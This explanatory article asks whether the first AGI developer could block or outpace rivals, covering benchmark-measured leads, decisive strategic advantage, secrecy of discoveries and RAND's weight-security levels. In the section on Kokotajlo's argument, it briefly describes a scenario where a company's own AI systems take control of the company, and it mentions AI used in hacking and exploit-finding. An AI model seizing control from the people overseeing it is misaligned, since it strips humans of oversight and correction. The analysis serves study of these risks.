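# Whether the first developer of AGI could stop rivals from releasing competing systems

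## What it would mean for the first developer to stop its rivals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do at least nearly all the intellectual work people can do, from writing software to running a research laboratory. Definitions differ in how capable the system must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires it to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires it to match them in every cognitive domain. Several US companies are openly trying to build such a system (*Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026), and one of them may well succeed before the rest. Its lead might let it decide who else may build and release comparable systems, or might bring it little more than a few quarters of strong business results.

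Whether the first developer can stop its rivals affects the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a careful first developer tests its system for months, finds that the system sometimes works against its instructions, and holds it back until engineers fix the fault. If a careless company releases a similar system in the meantime, the first developer's caution has protected nobody. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, accept that most of the risks they list exist even when only one's adversary is racing.

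A long lead would ease this problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues for an American lead over China, suggests that a leader could use part of its lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical point. He expects no pause if the lead is only two months. In the game-theoretic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the leader puts safety first once reliable monitoring confirms that its rival will remain unable to deploy AGI for a long time. Without that confirmation, even a leader that is far ahead has a reason to hurry.

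Yet a developer that could stop everyone else would itself hold a great deal of power. One catastrophe on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list involves an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants, when the owner wants to dominate others. Aschenbrenner, though enthusiastic about winning, warns that superintelligence (AI far more capable than AGI) would give its holders "the power to crush opposition". The leading company may also be reckless, and it could use the same means to keep a more careful rival off the market.

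### Leads and how to measure them

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was in early December 2026. Compute means the chips and machine time that developers use to train and run models. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Moonshot cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains that anyone with enough compute can use such a model however they like, including for cyber attacks.

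The leader is the developer with the most capable system, and a follower is any developer trying to match it. The gap between them can be measured as a time lead, which is how long the follower needs to match the leader's current system, or as a capability lead, which is how much more the leader's system can do than the follower's at a given moment.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the two models just named on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built for tracking models over time. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a capability lead of 31 points. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so the time lead was about three months. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the gaps were 45 points and 177 days.

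These figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, and the follower may take more or less time than the leader did to get from there to the leader's current level. The measured lag also grows by a day for each day the follower releases nothing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days of its lag were added after that. Raschka also dates everything from public releases, and points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

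A developer's lead can also grow in capability while staying the same in time. At the pace of autumn 2026, a three-month lead amounted to roughly 30 points on this index. If research ran ten times faster, the same lead would amount to roughly 300 points, and a follower still three months behind would have a far weaker system than the leader. Much of the disagreement over whether a first developer could stop its rivals is about whether research will speed up in something like this way.

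### Blocking, outpacing and three possible outcomes

Blocking means keeping a rival from building or releasing a system, for example by buying up the chips it needs for a training run. Outpacing means letting the rival release its system but staying far enough ahead that the release matters little, for example by answering every rival launch within a week with a better and cheaper model. Between them, blocking and outpacing can lead to three different outcomes.

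A rival is stopped most completely when it lacks the compute, knowledge or people to build a competing system. There is then no competing model for anyone to leak, steal or misuse.

In another, the rival can build the system but cannot release it. Something close to this happened in 2026, when ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, paused the worldwide rollout of its video generator Seedance after major film studios threatened legal action (Gul 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). A ban on release could protect the leader's sales but do very little to protect its lead, because the rival could still use the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment. A rival that uses its unreleased system for AI research may keep catching up.

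The remaining outcome is that the rival releases its system but the release makes little difference. Whether that is so depends on the kind of difference meant. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind the frontier at launch by Raschka's measure. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that it and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. The release still mattered to customers despite the three-month gap, because they need a model that is good enough for the job and often prefer a cheap one.

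Outpacing rivals does even less to reduce catastrophic risk. A released model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen can do so whether or not a better model exists. The better model helps only if it supplies a defence, such as faster vaccines, and people deploy that defence in time. Outpacing may therefore preserve a leader's position without keeping dangerous systems out of circulation. If a rival's model is open-weight, nobody can withdraw it later.

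### The rivals in December 2026

The leader's closest competitors are other American companies. Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. Whichever of them reached AGI first would share a legal system with the others, and often suppliers and a pool of staff. It could therefore use some ordinary methods against them, such as lawsuits, lobbying for licences and exclusive contracts for chips. But rivals of this size can use the same methods, and some of them own the data centres or design the chips that a leader would want to deny them.

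Chinese developers pose a different problem, partly because there are so many. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and others maintain their own model families, and new developers can come from other industries. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, a model that Gul reports it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul concludes that China would remain competitive even if one or two of its companies faltered. To stop these rivals, a leading American developer would need a method that worked on all of them at once, before they published their weights.

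The Chinese government is better placed to do that. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through online interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that days later a state-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Webster interprets this as a sign that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not settled how to balance them. The supply of Chinese open-weight models could well shrink, but an American company would not make that decision.

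States can be rivals too. A government can fund a national project, take over a domestic company, or steal a foreign model's weights, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies cannot currently prevent. It can also use force, and *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the possibility that adversaries of the United States would risk even nuclear escalation to keep it from acquiring powerful AI alone. A company cannot stop a foreign state by suing or outbidding it. Stopping one takes deterrence, a treaty or an attack, and the company would need its own government for any of these.

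That government is likely to take an active role. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reports that the US National Security Agency has taken a key role in a programme for testing models. The testing is voluntary for now, but a company that could realistically shut out all its rivals should expect closer attention from the state it operates in.

### Decisive strategic advantage

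In its strongest form, stopping rivals would mean having a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The advantage is relative to what others have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

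A company can block a competitor without having anything close to a decisive strategic advantage. An injunction against one product, for example, stops only one release. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* in effect equates such an advantage with the ability to stop every rival for good, including governments. It redefines the advantage as the unilateral ability, together with the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own.

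The essay counts willingness to act because many actors avoid risk or have moral or political limits, and a weapon that its holder would never use can hardly be decisive. The early Cold War, which the essay describes separately as a close analogue to being first with superintelligence, offers a possible example. Only the United States then had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and senior officers argued for a preventive war while that advantage lasted. Eisenhower balked at the expected number of dead, and the Soviet Union went on to build bombers and missiles. People dispute whether an attack would have worked. In the LessWrong comments on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled a country that had survived the German invasion. More relevant to a company, Grace added that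 even if the United States could have dominated the world that way, a small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard to do so.

In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimated that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, the resulting $10 trillion a year would still be only a modest share of world output. After a 1,000-fold gain, the team would be smaller than the world's militaries. AI companies have since grown, and one starting from $65 billion a year would need about a 150-fold gain to reach $10 trillion, which is still enormous but far less than a team in 2014 would have needed.

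Researchers disagree about whether a lead could become that large. Some expect it to erode, as leads in earlier technologies usually did. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) gives the economic version of this argument, which is that rivals can also invest, imitate and move resources into the field. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that advancing the frontier may get harder with each step while catching up stays comparatively easy, since followers can learn from the leader's products. They also question whether being one step ahead would be enough. If successive levels of AI capability were numbered, level 30 might dominate level 15 but have no decisive advantage over level 29. In that case, a leader whose rivals stayed close behind would never gain a decisive advantage over them.

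The opposite view is that AGI lets a lead compound. The usual mechanism is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up the development of better AI systems. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because it might separate roughly human-level systems from systems well beyond human level. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a related belief, that past a certain point the leader could keep or widen its advantage indefinitely. RAND describes slower feedback loops that do not require self-improving AI, in which a widely used product generates data for improving the next one and profits pay for infrastructure that others cannot match. Its simulations produced both convergence and runaway leads, depending on whether such feedback passed a threshold. In 2014, Christiano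 thought that very fast and surprising jumps in capability could bring a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

A leader that wants to stay ahead of its rivals can keep its discoveries secret, use its own AI for AI research, and restrict its product to prevent distillation, in which rivals train their own models on its outputs. But it also needs revenue, faces competition on price, and attracts new entrants by showing that AGI is possible. It can withhold its best model, though this would reduce its income and might frustrate its staff. It can also try to control chips, memory and data centres, turn to courts and regulators, or, with a state's backing, use force or sabotage. Rivals that expect any of this may speed up their own work, steal technology they cannot build, or attack first.

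## How long leads at the frontier have lasted

Past leads give a rough idea of how long the first developer of AGI would have before a rival matched it. Since early 2024, the typical top model has held first place for about seven weeks, and the best open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by three to six months. These figures come from public test scores, which probably make leads look somewhat shorter than they are.

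### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most of the evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, therefore links benchmarks using models tested on more than one of them. The results of models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is.

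For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which gives the score to expect from a model of capability C:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should get half the marks, and s is how steeply scores rise around that point. Epoch estimates these values jointly for all models and benchmarks, and includes only models with at least four benchmark results. It arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. A ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

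Converting a gap in points into months requires a rate of progress. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score available at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the top score rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15.5 points a year after that (90% interval 13 to 18). In September 2026, Epoch estimated a slightly lower rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gap is a little over four months of progress. The earlier interval of 13 to 18 points a year gives a range of 3.3 to 4.6 months.

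### Leads among the closed developers

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to the July edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Most lawsuits take longer than seven weeks, and passing a new law takes longer still. A leader that took the six-month safety pause Aschenbrenner suggests would probably be overtaken several times.

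The seven-week figure is for individual models, however, and a company's new model can replace its own earlier one at the top. In the scores that Epoch AI published with its trend analysis, four OpenAI models in a row (o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro) held the top spot from 16 April 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. OpenAI therefore led for seven months, and the length of a company's lead matters more here than the length of any one model's. But OpenAI was never far ahead for long. In July, xAI's Grok 4 came within a point and a half of o3-pro, a gap equal to about a month of progress.

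The contest was just as close in autumn 2026. On 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174 to GPT-6 Astra's 169, more than the earlier trend would have predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, calls them the two models that top the index.

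So a lead equal to four months of progress disappeared in about a week. The frontier usually takes four months to rise by five points, but a particular rival may need less time. Fable 5.2's five-point lead was over the last model OpenAI had released, and OpenAI must have been far along with the next one.

Release dates alone can produce this pattern. Suppose two companies are level and both improve by 14 points a year. One releases a model, the other releases its own a little over four months later, and the first releases another within a week. The public record will show a five-point lead that lasted a week, although neither company was ever ahead. If they instead took turns every two months, each new model would lead by about 2.3 points until the next one came out. Companies that are close to level can therefore be expected to swap the lead often, and the size of each jump is weak evidence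 of which one is actually ahead.

Some changes of leader may also be noise. Epoch refits all the scores together when new results arrive, so a model's score can change after its release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than it had in November. Three points would be two and a half months of progress, but Claude Fable 5.1 also rose from 164 to 166 by late October, so much of the difference probably came from a change in the scale. In November, Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) introduced a method for estimating how likely one model is to be better than another. Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%, but the chance that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%. If some of the 17 changes were ties,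 the seven-week median makes leads look shorter than they were.

GPT-4 led for a year, which shows that a much longer lead is possible. Rivals took that long to match it, and OpenAI released nothing that scored higher in the meantime. A first AGI could be a similar jump in capability. But the frontier was then advancing at about half its later speed, and no model since has led for nearly as long.

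### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models have stayed further behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated their average lag since January 2023 at about three months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times there was no gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was rated on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a gap of eight points, which *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

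Eight points should represent more than six months of progress, but Epoch estimates a lag of four months because of how it decides that an open model has caught up. It refits the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counts the open model as level if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the refits. An open model that is probably still slightly worse can pass this test. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months, in line with the conversion from points.

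A different kind of measurement gives a similar lag. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to calculate that the best open models are about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones. In Mozilla's fit, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so this lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can.

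It is less clear that the gap is closing. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended a trend line on one Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin had little confidence in this projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind by Raschka's calculation, which uses a different Artificial Analysis index. The lags at launch in Raschka's data vary widely, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. A follower seems able to stay within a few months of the frontier, perhaps partly through distillation, but catching up and staying level is harder.

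The lag also depends on the skill. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about the same as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. That lag is roughly twice Raschka's overall figure, but open models could still do harm. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 used published security fixes to work out attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each.

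### How far to trust the scores

Most of the known faults in these measurements make the leader's advantage look smaller than it is. One is saturation. On a logistic curve, the same gain in capability that raises one model's score from 50% to 73% raises a stronger model's score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, and a few badly marked questions could hide that difference. Harder tests help only once someone has written them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A leader would use those capabilities to extend its lead.

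Perfect scores are also a problem, because the curve never reaches 100% and a perfect score would imply unlimited capability. Someone has to choose a cap, and Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. The choice of cap and the choice of tests could each move a measured lead in either direction. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to compare all models on one fixed set. An old set hides gaps between recent models that have all mastered it, and a new set hides gaps between early models that all fail it.

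Developers can also train their models to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. If so, open models lag by more than the published three or four months.

Leads measured from public releases can be wrong because closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest system. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Leaving out such models understates how far open-weight models are behind the frontier. It can understate or overstate the gap between two closed companies, since the follower may also have an unreleased model.

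Even after a model is released, its benchmark scores may understate what the leader's own engineers can do with it when the safeguards are off. Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index. Testers using the API got a refusal instead, which they could retry on the weaker model or mark as a failure. Both choices tend to lower the score.

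A single overall score can also hide which developer leads in a particular skill. According to Lee, when GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, it set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. A company that wanted to speed up its own programming might have preferred the model in second place. A developer can therefore be first overall without being first in the skill it needs to stay ahead, though this does not make leads look longer or shorter in general.

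A model that matches another on tests may still be less useful for real work. DeepSeek-R1 was about four months behind the frontier when it came out in January 2025, yet Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but it suggests that followers catch up on tests before they catch up in practice. Public scores can also overstate how close the leaders are to AGI. When Hong gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch's work, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

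## Keeping discoveries secret, and how they get out

Even a lead of a few months might give lasting control over rivals if AGI sped up research and the leader kept its discoveries secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, made the best-known version of this argument in 2019 but afterwards found a mistake in it.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even though he accepted Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People often cited this forecast as a reason not to worry about one project dominating the world, since progress would be gradual and many projects would share in it.

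He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology moved 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so a company might only need to keep an ordinary lead while technology sped up.

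No country got 30 years ahead of all the others during the Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo attributed this to how bad whole economies are at keeping secrets. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. A company developing AGI would have far fewer people to watch, and would need to keep its secrets for years rather than decades. Spying may also help rivals less than expected. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

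Kokotajlo imagined a scenario in which the leading companies start keeping their discoveries secret early in the transition. The first company is a year ahead, but leaks later cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but if progress were 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. By his own 30-year standard, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

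### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo explained the larger problem in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), using a toy model. Each project makes progress by discovering ideas, and decides whether to hoard or share each one. Everyone can use a shared idea, but only its discoverer can use a hoarded one until someone else finds it independently. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones:

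ideas found per year = k × (public ideas + the project's own hoarded ideas)

Here k is the same constant for every project. The leader can use the most ideas, so it discovers new ones fastest and its advantage in ideas grows. Kokotajlo mistakenly treated this as a growing, or at least stable, lead in time.

Suppose the leader has hoarded 100 ideas that its rival lacks. If the field finds 100 ideas a year and the rival can use them all, the rival needs a year to reach the leader's current total. If the field finds 1,000 a year, the rival needs about five weeks. A three-year lead is 300 ideas at the slower pace and 3,000 at the faster one, so a leader with that lead would have to hoard another 2,700 ideas to stay three years ahead after the pace increased. One assumption of the original argument was that a leader could keep a three-year lead through a speed-up like this.

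If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader's advantage could grow in number of ideas without growing in time. Suppose the leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and both double their stock every year. After three years they have 1,600 and 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

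In practice, projects also learn a great deal from public research. Kokotajlo considers a leader that gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources. Suppose this leader is 100 ideas ahead when the field speeds up. Over the next year, both projects gain 900 ideas from public research, while the leader finds another 100 itself and the follower finds 90. The lead grows to 110 ideas, but at 990 ideas a year, the follower needs only about six weeks to gain that many.

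A leader can therefore keep its time lead while progress speeds up only if it produces much of the speed-up itself. Kokotajlo concluded that, for a project contributing a small share of general progress, keeping a three-year lead would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

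A reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that such a model might be better. It would still not support the original argument, because a hoard of 100 ideas does not grow when the rest of the field speeds up. The model also leaves out compute, which AI researchers need to test most of their ideas.

### What else lengthens or shortens a lead

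Kokotajlo's review lists other factors that help or hurt the leader. A leader benefits from being the only one able to use the ideas it hoards, and it can lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. Being known as the leader attracts talent and investment, and a widely used product brings in data. But the leader loses income by not selling its innovations, and it loses ideas to spies, hackers, leaks and defections. Kokotajlo added that a lead measured in time shrinks automatically as the field speeds up, and he thought only very strong factors in the leader's favor could overcome this. A company that goes quiet would also lose some of the factors in its favor, since it needs a public product to collect data from users and may need one to attract investors.

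Christiano thought a major world power could plausibly pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, but he did not think the same of a company. One reason to treat them differently is that a state can pay for a secret project by taxing a growing economy, while a company that hoards its technology depends on its investors' patience. A state can also imprison people who reveal its secrets.

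Kokotajlo replied that small groups have often gained control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps some "skullduggery", rather than going to war with it. He usually also assumed that the company's own AI systems had already taken control of the company. In that case, its managers would not decide which rivals could release their models.

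### Staff, papers and products

The ideas a leader would want to keep secret could save a rival a lot of compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a follower missing a full year of new ideas would need nearly three times as much compute to match the leader. A rival with plenty of chips might simply use more of them, but one short of chips has a strong reason to get the ideas.

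Rivals can most easily get a company's discoveries by hiring someone who knows them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in 2025 Meta recruited several prominent OpenAI researchers for its Superintelligence Lab. That year Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed that talent was still flowing between leading laboratories and countries, which they took as a sign that a true race to AGI had not begun. A company can forbid departing engineers to take code with them, but they will still remember which experiments failed. California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompete agreements.

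Companies try to limit how much each employee knows. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most Meta employees cannot enter the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this kind of separation the central principle of their security advice. Separation reduces how much a departing employee can take to a rival, but it also makes it harder for researchers to learn from each other.

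Some of the most valuable ideas are very easy to pass on. Experts at RAND's workshop said the idea behind the transformer, the design underlying most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The 20 experts RAND consulted consistently gave the highest priority to leaks through people, though this is a judgement about risk and doesn't show how many secrets actually escape this way.

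Developers have also published many of their ideas. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, and researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind described a method for learning from human preferences that later helped turn language models into useful assistants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone who had obtained the preference-learning method before publication could have used it to improve every later generation of their models.

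A leader can stop publishing while continuing to read what others publish. DeepSeek released technical reports on its V3 and R1 models, which American developers could study as easily as anyone else. Published research speeds up both the leader and its followers. In Kokotajlo's model, a leader that relies heavily on public research still loses some of its time lead when the whole field speeds up.

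Even if a company publishes nothing about its methods, its product can show that they work. OpenAI withheld most of the details of o1 in September 2024, but the release showed that training a model to reason at length before answering could bring large gains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of a concept that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, only about four months after the first version of o1. Rivals can learn still more through distillation.

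A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign, so a leader might keep it secret for much longer than a more visible discovery. But the first company to sell AGI would show every competitor that AGI can be built. Competitors would still have to work out how, which might take weeks for some ideas and years for others.

### Theft and RAND's five security levels

A rival can also steal the leader's ideas or the model's weights. Stolen ideas can improve many future models, but only if the rival has the compute, data and engineers to apply them. Stolen weights give the rival a working model immediately, though running it still takes compute. The copy falls behind the leader's newer models unless the rival can improve it or steal again.

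Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced a five-level scale for the security of model weights in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the kind of attack that a company's defences can probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
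| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Even level 5 is only a plausible defence against most of the attacks in its row. The most capable states can run more than 100 level-4 operations each year, and $10 million would be a very low price for them to pay for a frontier model.

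In late 2026 the leading companies were still around level 3. A *Financial Times* report of 4 December placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers using previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer could yet meet a standard that covered them.

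Other estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts frontier companies at roughly level 3, and a researcher guessed in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, that most were moving from level 2 to level 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave a range of 2 to 3 in 2025. These are rough judgements, but none suggests that a leading company could reliably keep its weights from a determined major power.

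Recent incidents suggest that some attacks need far fewer resources than a state has. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with help from an Anthropic model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, the day its limited release began. Anthropic had also accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but a company trying to protect its lead would need to avoid repeating these mistakes.

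There is less public evidence about successful spying by states. Constantin mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, and quotes a filing in which Anthropic says that people using false identities have sought jobs at the company and warns that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure employees. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that security experts at major laboratories had told him China had probably already penetrated those laboratories. This is second-hand, and successful spying would leave little public evidence.

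Better security is possible but would slow the leader down. Former White House official Brianna Rosen recommends isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). To protect ideas at levels 4 and 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would add isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare and require government help. A company only a few weeks ahead might lose its lead while making these changes.

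### Whether leaks would speed up along with research

In 2019 Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only a little more frequent, even if research became 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that people would still work in ordinary companies and governments and use much the same internet. He was not very confident, because AI might make spying easier or harder.

The leader's advantage in ideas grows only if its research speeds up more than leaks do. Suppose every discovery reaches rivals after six months. A leader that makes 100 discoveries a year then has about 50 that its rivals lack. If it makes 1,000 a year and the delay stays the same, it has about 500. But if leaks also become ten times faster, the delay falls to about 18 days and it has about 50 again.

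AI could speed up leaks, since spies and hackers can use it too, as the Hacktron researchers did. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Rivals can also use AI to work out how the leader's products work. They would start with more clues than the original inventors had, so it is not obvious that AI would speed up inventing more than copying.

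Studying the leader's products to learn its discoveries works much better for a rival whose AI is nearly as good as the leader's. A rival with much weaker systems might take months to understand a new product, and by then the leader would have replaced it. A large initial lead could therefore help to preserve itself by slowing the spread of ideas.

AI might also reduce leaks by replacing many of the employees whom rivals could hire or spies could bribe. But it would create new ways for information to escape. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and automated research systems with broad access could reveal restricted information to unauthorized employees. A thief who copies the weights of an automated researcher also gets much of the leader's ability to do further research.

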